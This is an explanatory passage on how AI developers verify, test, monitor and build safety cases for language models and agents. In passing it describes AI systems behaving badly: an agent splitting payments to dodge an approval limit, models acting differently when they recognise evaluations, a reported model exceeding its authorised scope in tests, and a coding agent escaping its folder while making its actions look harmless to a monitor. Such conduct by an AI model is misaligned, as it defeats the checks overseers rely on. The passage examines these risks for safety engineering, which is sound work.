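Verification depends on the specification. If a specification for sorting didn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. People can read and correct a specification for sorting fairly easily, but nobody can write one for a fair summary of a contract, kind advice, or a reply that won't help anyone hurt others. A checker can enforce some narrow rules on such text, such as excluding any address on a confidential list, but those rules don't cover most of what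 matters.

Agents, which are language models that act through software tools, are in some ways easier to check than chatbots. A payment has an amount and a recipient, and a command to delete a file names the file, so a small program can inspect each action before it takes effect, like the trolley's monitor. Engineers may be able to verify that program. But the rules it enforces have to cover sequences of actions. If an agent needs approval for any payment over £100, it can still make ten payments of £99 without approval unless the rules also limit the total. A program that only checks whether an email's recipient is approved also cannot detect a lie in the email.

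### How developers train, evaluate and monitor

Developers use examples and judgements where they can't write a specification. In safety training, people or other models rate a model's replies, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. Testers then look for prompts that still produce bad behaviour, and these prompts become new training examples. The procedure resembles adversarial training, except that the loss depends on a rater's opinion and the attacker can write any prompt.

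It also resembles the loop that Yang and colleagues used to train safety certificates, but it has no verifier. Their verifier kept finding faults in the robot arm's certificate after the search had found none. Without a verifier, a language model developer has to stop when the search finds nothing or time runs out.

Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers used AI systems to mitigate alignment failures, cases where a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Their task is a loop of training and testing in which they change how the model learns, measure the failure again, and keep what helps. Automation allows many more rounds, which is valuable if most ideas fail.

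More rounds of training and testing also make lucky results more likely, just as a developer who tests twenty equally faulty models may find one that passes by chance. Repeating the test on new prompts corrects this error, but it doesn't show whether training has removed the cause of the failure or only the signs that the tests measure. It also can't detect a failure that nobody has written a test for. The results are less certain still if the model recognises evaluations, because it may behave differently during them.

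Evaluations before release are most informative when the model fails them. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those failures alone show that the model can exceed its authority. A pass would have shown only that these tests had not made it do so, and adaptive attacks have often caused failures that a fixed set of tests did not.

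After release, developers monitor the model, for example with guardrail classifiers or a second model that reads an agent's actions. This evidence comes from real users, so developers do not have to guess what users will ask. However, a month without alarms may mean either that nothing went wrong or that the monitor missed the failures. Developers can plant known bad cases among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor catches, but real failures may be harder to recognise than planted ones. Monitoring also finds some failures only after they have done harm, unless the system holds back each action until the monitor has checked it.

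### Safety cases

Engineers in older industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. They divide the overall claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support or dispute.

Take an invented coding agent that may change files in one project folder and must not touch anything else. Its safety case might contain these claims:

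| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to leave the folder in at most 1 of 1,000 tasks | Safety training, with tests to measure the result |
| A monitor misses at most 1 in 20 attempts | Tests with planted attempts |
| The access controls fail to stop at most 1 in 100 attempts | Proof for the program that applies the rules, tests for the rest of the computer |
| The test tasks resemble the real ones | Records of use, and judgement |

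Training appears only in the first row, though the rate there comes from tests. A description of how the developer trained the agent makes a low rate more plausible but can't establish it. Proof contributes to the third row because the rule about the folder is precise and the program that enforces it can be small. The proof would assume that the operating system and the hardware work as described, so that row also needs tests.

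Multiplying the three rates gives one successful escape in 2 million tasks. That figure is correct only if the monitor and the access controls fail independently. If every attempt that defeats the access controls also escapes the monitor, the rate is one in 100,000, twenty times higher. That could easily happen, since an agent skilled enough to find a flaw in the access controls may also know how to make its actions look harmless. The case therefore needs a further claim about how the failures are related, and evidence for it is hard to get because double failures are rare in tests.

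In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs, so that the argument would cover a model's development as well as its release. These are harder to write because the model changes throughout the run. A test of Monday's weights does not cover Friday's, which may be more capable, and nobody can test the final weights before they exist. Claims that the model will behave well are therefore weak at the start of a run. It is easier to support claims about the model's surroundings, such as which networks it can reach and who can stop the run, because the computers and access rules can stay the same while the weights change. Engineers also have the best chance of proving these claims.
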